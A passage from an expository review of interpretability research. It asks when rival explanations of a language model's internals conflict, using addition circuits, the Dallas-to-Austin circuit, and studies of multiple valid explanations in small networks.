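But part of the success comes from replacing heads that the model hardly needs. In GPT-2, deleting heads gave almost the same question-answering scores as replacing them with programs, until about half had been deleted or replaced. In TinyLlama, another small model, the scores diverged after about a third. Hayes and colleagues point out that the heads that the programs fit best often attend mainly to the first token and contribute little. Up to those points, the question-answering scores don't show whether the programs explain the heads well.

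## When two groupings explain the same model differently

Readers who measure what one summary leaves out still won't know what to do when two summaries disagree. Researchers have grouped the neurons that language models use for addition by range and parity, by digit, and by period. They have drawn the Dallas circuit with separate boxes for the city and the state, and with one box for both. It isn't obvious which of these accounts conflict.

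Two different summaries of a model can both be true if they follow from the same more detailed description of it. They conflict if they predict different results for the same intervention, in which case at least one must be wrong.

### Four units in two groupings

Suppose a small model adds single-digit numbers with four units.

| Unit | Parity of the sums it fires for | Size of the sums it fires for |
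|---|---|---|
| A | Even | Under 10 |
| B | Even | 10 or more |
| C | Odd | Under 10 |
| D | Odd | 10 or more |

One researcher groups the units by parity, putting A with B and C with D. Another groups them by size, putting A with C and B with D. Both describe the units correctly, but each ignores one column of the table, which is the more detailed description.

The groupings conflict only if each researcher also claims that members of a group are interchangeable and members of different groups aren't. On 3 + 5, only A fires. Suppose someone turns A off and B on at the same strength. Under the parity grouping, this swaps one "even" unit for another, so the answer should still be 8. Under the size grouping, it swaps a "small" unit for a "large" one, so the answer should change.

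The result depends on what the units do to the output, so the same four units can support different claims on different tasks. If each unit raises the logits of all the sums it fires for, replacing A with B raises the logits of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 instead of 8, and the parity researcher's claim about replacement is false. The size researcher's claim is also false, because replacing A with C raises the logits of the odd numbers under 10 instead of 8. If the model only had to say "even" or "odd", A and B could have the same effect, and the parity researcher would be right.

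A list of labels usually describes only when units fire, so two lists rarely conflict. A diagram that puts several features in one box also implies that it doesn't matter which of them is active. To find out whether two groupings conflict, a researcher has to state what each implies about replacing one feature with another in the same group, then look for an intervention for which these implications differ.

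### Heuristics or a helix

Addition is the clearest real case. Nikankin and colleagues describe many separate rules, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a single calculation on a helix. Patching showed that the helix matters to the answer. Differences between the two studies make their results hard to compare.

| | Bag of heuristics | Helix and Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Llama3.1-8B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J |
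| Most detailed results | Llama3-8B | GPT-J |
| Numbers in the prompt | 0 to 300 | 0 to 99 |
| Neurons studied in that model | 3,200 per operator, from the last 16 layers | 4,587, from the whole model |
| What the description fits | The neuron's activation, sometimes times its effect on the right answer | The input to the neuron's nonlinear function |

Both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark's most detailed results come from one of these models, but Nikankin and colleagues' do not. The range of numbers also matters because many of Nikankin and colleagues' prompts contain three-digit numbers, which GPT-J seems to represent differently from smaller ones. The straight-line trend in its number states breaks off with a jump at 100.

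The studies also focus on different stages of the computation. In GPT-J, Nikankin and colleagues restricted the MLP neurons only from layer 17 onward, where a classifier could already read the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the helix for the sum is complete by layer 18. If so, many heuristic neurons in GPT-J work in layers where the sum already exists, and a neuron labeled "result is even" might be helping to read out the answer rather than calculate it.

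### One neuron with two descriptions

A rule and a wave can describe the same neuron. Suppose the input to a neuron's nonlinear function is

10 cos(2π(s − 8)/10) − 9

where s is the sum of the two numbers. The input is 1 when s ends in 8, about −0.9 when it ends in 7 or 9, and lower still for other sums. If the nonlinear function replaces negative values with zero, the neuron is active only when the sum ends in 8. One researcher could label it "ends in 8", and another could describe it as a wave of period 10 with its peak at 8. Both descriptions would be correct.

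One of the two ways to combine the accounts is to treat periodic features as part of a larger mechanism, as Nikankin and colleagues do. They argue that earlier work on these features gives only a partial view, because the mechanism also involves many other features and heuristics that rely on the periodic ones. Their list of rules fits this view, since it includes parity and last digits, which repeat regularly, as well as ranges and equal operands, which don't.

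The opposite view is that the heuristics are pieces of a trigonometric method. Kantamneni and Tegmark don't state this view, but their neuron fits imply it. If the input to each important neuron is a sum of waves and straight lines, then a heuristic like "ends in 8" may be only the part of a wave that exceeds the neuron's threshold. The clusters that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama support this view more directly, because the output vectors within a cluster add up to an angle that encodes the sum.

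Range rules are harder to explain with waves alone. A wave of period 100 that peaks at 165 and is cut off like the one above is positive for sums from 158 to 172, but also from 58 to 72. A neuron that follows the rule "result between 150 and 180" should be inactive at 65. But the helix could still explain a neuron with only one band, because it also has a straight-line component that could suppress the lower band.

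Both views need periodic features, because size alone isn't precise enough. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number states with an R² of 0.997. But when they added numbers by their positions along this line, they got less than 20% of the sums under 100 right, while GPT-J gets more than 80% right.

### Predictions that can separate the accounts

GPT-J's mistakes in addition fit both accounts equally well, so they don't help us choose between them. When GPT-J gets a sum wrong, its answer is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. This fits the helix, because numbers that are 10 apart have the same positions on the dials of period 2, 5 and 10. It also fits the heuristics. If the right answer is 158, then 148 and 168 also satisfy "even" and "ends in 8", and only the range heuristics count against them.

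Kantamneni and Tegmark also checked whether the model was failing to carry. If so, answers that are 10 too low should be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, but they found no significant difference. They suspect the mistakes arise when the model reads the answer from the helix, which would be consistent with either description of the late neurons.

A replacement test like the one for the four units would be more useful. Suppose a model has neurons for sums ending in 7, 8 and 9. If they implement separate rules, each supports only answers with its own last digit. If they are parts of one wave of period 10, the neuron for 8 supports an answer w by cos(2π(w − 8)/10), so it also supports answers ending in 7 and 9, but less strongly.

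Suppose someone turns off the neuron for 8 and turns on the neurons for 7 and 9, each at 0.62 times the original strength. The table shows the support for answers with different last digits before and after this change.

| Last digit of the answer | Separate rules, before | Separate rules, after | One wave, before | One wave, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
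| 9 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

If the neurons form one wave, the replacement changes nothing, because two waves that peak on either side of 8 add up to a wave that peaks at 8. If they are separate rules, the replacement removes support for 8 and adds support for two wrong digits. The two accounts conflict about the effect of this replacement, even though both can correctly describe when each neuron fires.

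Real neurons may not fit either column neatly. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that most of the GPT-J neurons with the largest direct effects promote and suppress number tokens at regular intervals, often with the same period as their input. But simple trigonometric functions don't describe these patterns well. A neuron that promotes only 8, 18, 28 and so on would also have a period of 10, so regular intervals alone don't show that the neurons form a wave.

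The answer may also vary between models. The helix for the sum has less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified method, because its MLP layers are more complicated and some of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B look unlike those in GPT-J. They also note that some one-layer networks learn modular addition with a different algorithm, "Pizza", so the Clock could be one of several methods in a larger model. It would help to run the replacement test on the same sums and the same neurons in both GPT-J and Llama.

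### Neurons or transcoder features

The choice of unit can change an explanation even before anyone groups the units. On the capitals questions, Patel and colleagues' program grouped about 60% of the transcoder features but only 22% of the MLP neurons. The per-graph averages show that this gap has two sources.

| | Transcoder features | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the graph | 44.6 | 148.1 |
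| Units in a group | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| Units outside every group | 17.8 | 116.0 |

Patel and colleagues kept about 150 neurons per graph so that a similar number of units would end up in groups. The percentages therefore compare graphs of very different sizes, and the program tends to group a smaller share of a larger graph. On the 15 graphs that people also annotated, the program grouped 54% of the 50 most influential transcoder features, but only 45% of the top 150. The 45% is still about twice the share for neurons, although the prompts were different. So graph size probably explains only part of the gap.

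More importantly, a step can be missing from one graph, as "Vermont" is from the neuron graph for Burlington. The neuron graph for Wilmington, Delaware, lacks the groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey that appear in the transcoder graph. These groups may show which alternatives the model considers, though they aren't steps toward the answer.

Two graphs may be compatible even if one lacks a group that the other has. The neurons that represent Vermont could have fallen below the pruning cutoff, or the program could have failed to recognize them from their descriptions. The graphs would conflict if someone concluded from the neuron graph that the model never uses Vermont as an intermediate step. If that were true, replacing the Vermont information with information about another state would have no effect on the answer.

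A fair test takes some care, because a transcoder feature has no exact counterpart among the neurons. A researcher could record how changing the "Vermont" features alters the MLP layers' output, change that output in the same way in the original model, and compare the result with what each graph predicts.

Arora and colleagues show that neurons can also carry the intermediate step. They traced the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found 257 neurons with high attribution, then selected 23 by hand that had especially meaningful descriptions. These neurons formed the same six kinds of group that Lindsey and colleagues had found with features in Claude: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. For instance, when they suppressed "Texas", the model named the capital of another state.

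One neuron, described as responding to "is" in statements about state capitals, had a consistent role across questions. Turning it down changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions tested.

These results don't contradict the low share that Patel and colleagues found, because people got a clear circuit by keeping only 23 of the 257 neurons, or 9%. They also chose which steering strength to report for each group. The model, the descriptions and the method of grouping differed too, so comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of the unit.

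The grouping method affects the result even for neurons in the same model. *ADAG* put Dallas and Texas in one group, while the hand-made diagram separated them. That separation is less clear than the labels make it look, because one of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. Asking the model a question about Houston could help show whether these two neurons really differ from those in the "Texas" group.

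A result that seems to favor one kind of unit may also partly reflect how researchers selected the important units. Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients, which averages a unit's gradient over several steps between two inputs. With this method, circuits of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. The team then used RelP, which freezes the model's nonlinear steps and needs only one backward pass. The gap closed, even though the model and both kinds of unit stayed the same.

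Dictionaries can also differ because of the random seed, which sets the starting weights for training. Several sets of features can rebuild the same activations about equally well, so two training runs may end with different sets. One dictionary might have a "blue square" feature, while another has separate features for "blue" and "square". Such dictionaries don't contradict each other if they imply the same changes in the model's state. Stitching can show whether one dictionary contains information that the other lacks, but it can't show whether a circuit found with one would also appear with the other. Researchers can check this by training several dictionaries, repeating the grouping with each and seeing which steps reappear.

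### Thousands of explanations for one small network

With language models, it is always possible that one more experiment would rule out all but one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether explanations are identifiable in networks small enough to search systematically for them. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of parameter values. Similarly, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the chosen tests.

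Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. You can build XOR from simpler logic gates in many ways, such as "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or b without a". The researchers counted 56 such formulas in a family that allows up to three levels of gates. They then looked for explanations in two ways.

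- Starting with circuits, they ran every possible part of the network on its own and kept the parts that still computed XOR perfectly. There were 85. For each one, they looked for logic gates that matched the activations of its neurons, and found an average of about 536 complete interpretations.
- Starting with algorithms, they took two formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that held the intermediate values. They tested each match with interchange interventions and found 159 with perfect accuracy, including some for both formulas.

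Altogether, this gives more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network.

The same neuron can be interpreted in different ways, depending on how its activations are grouped. Suppose its activation is a + b, where a and b are each 0 or 1. The neuron appears to compute "a or b" with a cutoff at 0.5, and "a and b" with a cutoff at 1.5. Both interpretations follow from the finer description that it counts the inputs that are 1. But if the rest of the network depends only on this neuron, neither interpretation is enough to explain XOR, because the output has to differ between activations of 0 and 1 and also between activations of 1 and 2. Méloux and colleagues reject an interpretation if later neurons depend on a distinction that it ignores, but it can still be accepted if other neurons supply the missing information.

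Under this definition, two explanations are incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. They don't have to disagree about the result of an intervention. For example, if a network computes a gate in one layer and passes the value on to the next, one explanation could locate the gate in the first layer and another in the second, and both would be right.

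Each of the 159 matches correctly predicted the network's output after every swap tested, so any two that cover the same swap made the same prediction. They could still disagree about other interventions, such as swapping several values together or setting a neuron to a value it never normally takes. The interpretations of circuits are less secure, because the researchers checked them only against the neurons' activations, and interventions might rule out many of those interpretations.

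Méloux and colleagues found more explanations for larger networks. They trained networks on various logic gates and increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five. Among networks for which they found any explanation, the median number rose from 38 to about 910,000 when they started with circuits, and from 8 to about 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation when they started with circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match when they started with algorithms. The circuit counts are, if anything, too low, because the search skipped circuits that used most of the network.

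The implications for language models are less clear. A logic gate with two inputs has only four cases, apart from the random noise added in training, so little evidence could rule out an explanation, while arithmetic prompts provide tens of thousands of cases. The number of explanations also fell when a network had to learn several gates at once, at least up to four gates. A language model uses its neurons for far more tasks, which may allow fewer alternative explanations.

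Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers, which had only three neurons each. If the earlier layers contain even one working circuit, the whole network has at least that many. They acknowledge that all their networks differ greatly from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem of multiple working circuits to disappear at larger scales should show why.

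### Stricter tests or several useful explanations

One response is to require more of an explanation, most obviously that it be simple, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough. In their experiments, choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate, and it seems arbitrary to reject a different algorithm because it needs one more neuron.

They see more promise in the full requirements of causal abstraction. An explanation would have to account for all the network's states, and researchers could leave out a component only if they showed by intervention that it doesn't matter. For the bag of heuristics, this would mean explaining what the unlabeled neurons do and how the labeled ones combine. Researchers would also have to restrict how they map an algorithm onto a network, since an unrestricted map can make almost any algorithm fit.

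Another proposal is to combine several kinds of evidence instead of relying on one score. Méloux and colleagues cite Vilas and colleagues (2024), who draw on cognitive neuroscience and recommend testing explanations at several levels. An explanation of how a model adds numbers would be more convincing if it predicted the effects of interventions, the model's mistakes and its behavior on word problems, because a false explanation is less likely to pass all three tests.

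The other response is to accept several explanations if each helps someone predict or control the model. Wu and colleagues relied partly on this view when they defended distributed alignment search against the charge that it can misrepresent a model's mechanism. Méloux and colleagues point out a precedent in physics. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results, so by the definition used here they merely differ.

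Different purposes call for different summaries. To change a model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, someone needs a group of features for Texas that they can replace as a whole. To predict which sums a model will get wrong, they need to know how strongly each rule affects the answer. The most demanding purpose may be to make sure that a model can no longer do something harmful. If several circuits can each produce the behavior, disabling one may not stop it, so the explanation has to include every such circuit, not just one that is sufficient to produce the behavior.

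Several explanations of the same model can all be accepted only if they don't contradict each other. Two explanations of GPT-J would conflict if one implied that the neurons for sums ending in 7 and 9 can replace those for sums ending in 8, and the other implied that they can't. A researcher who only wants to know when the neurons fire can use either explanation, but one who wants to edit them has to find out which is right.
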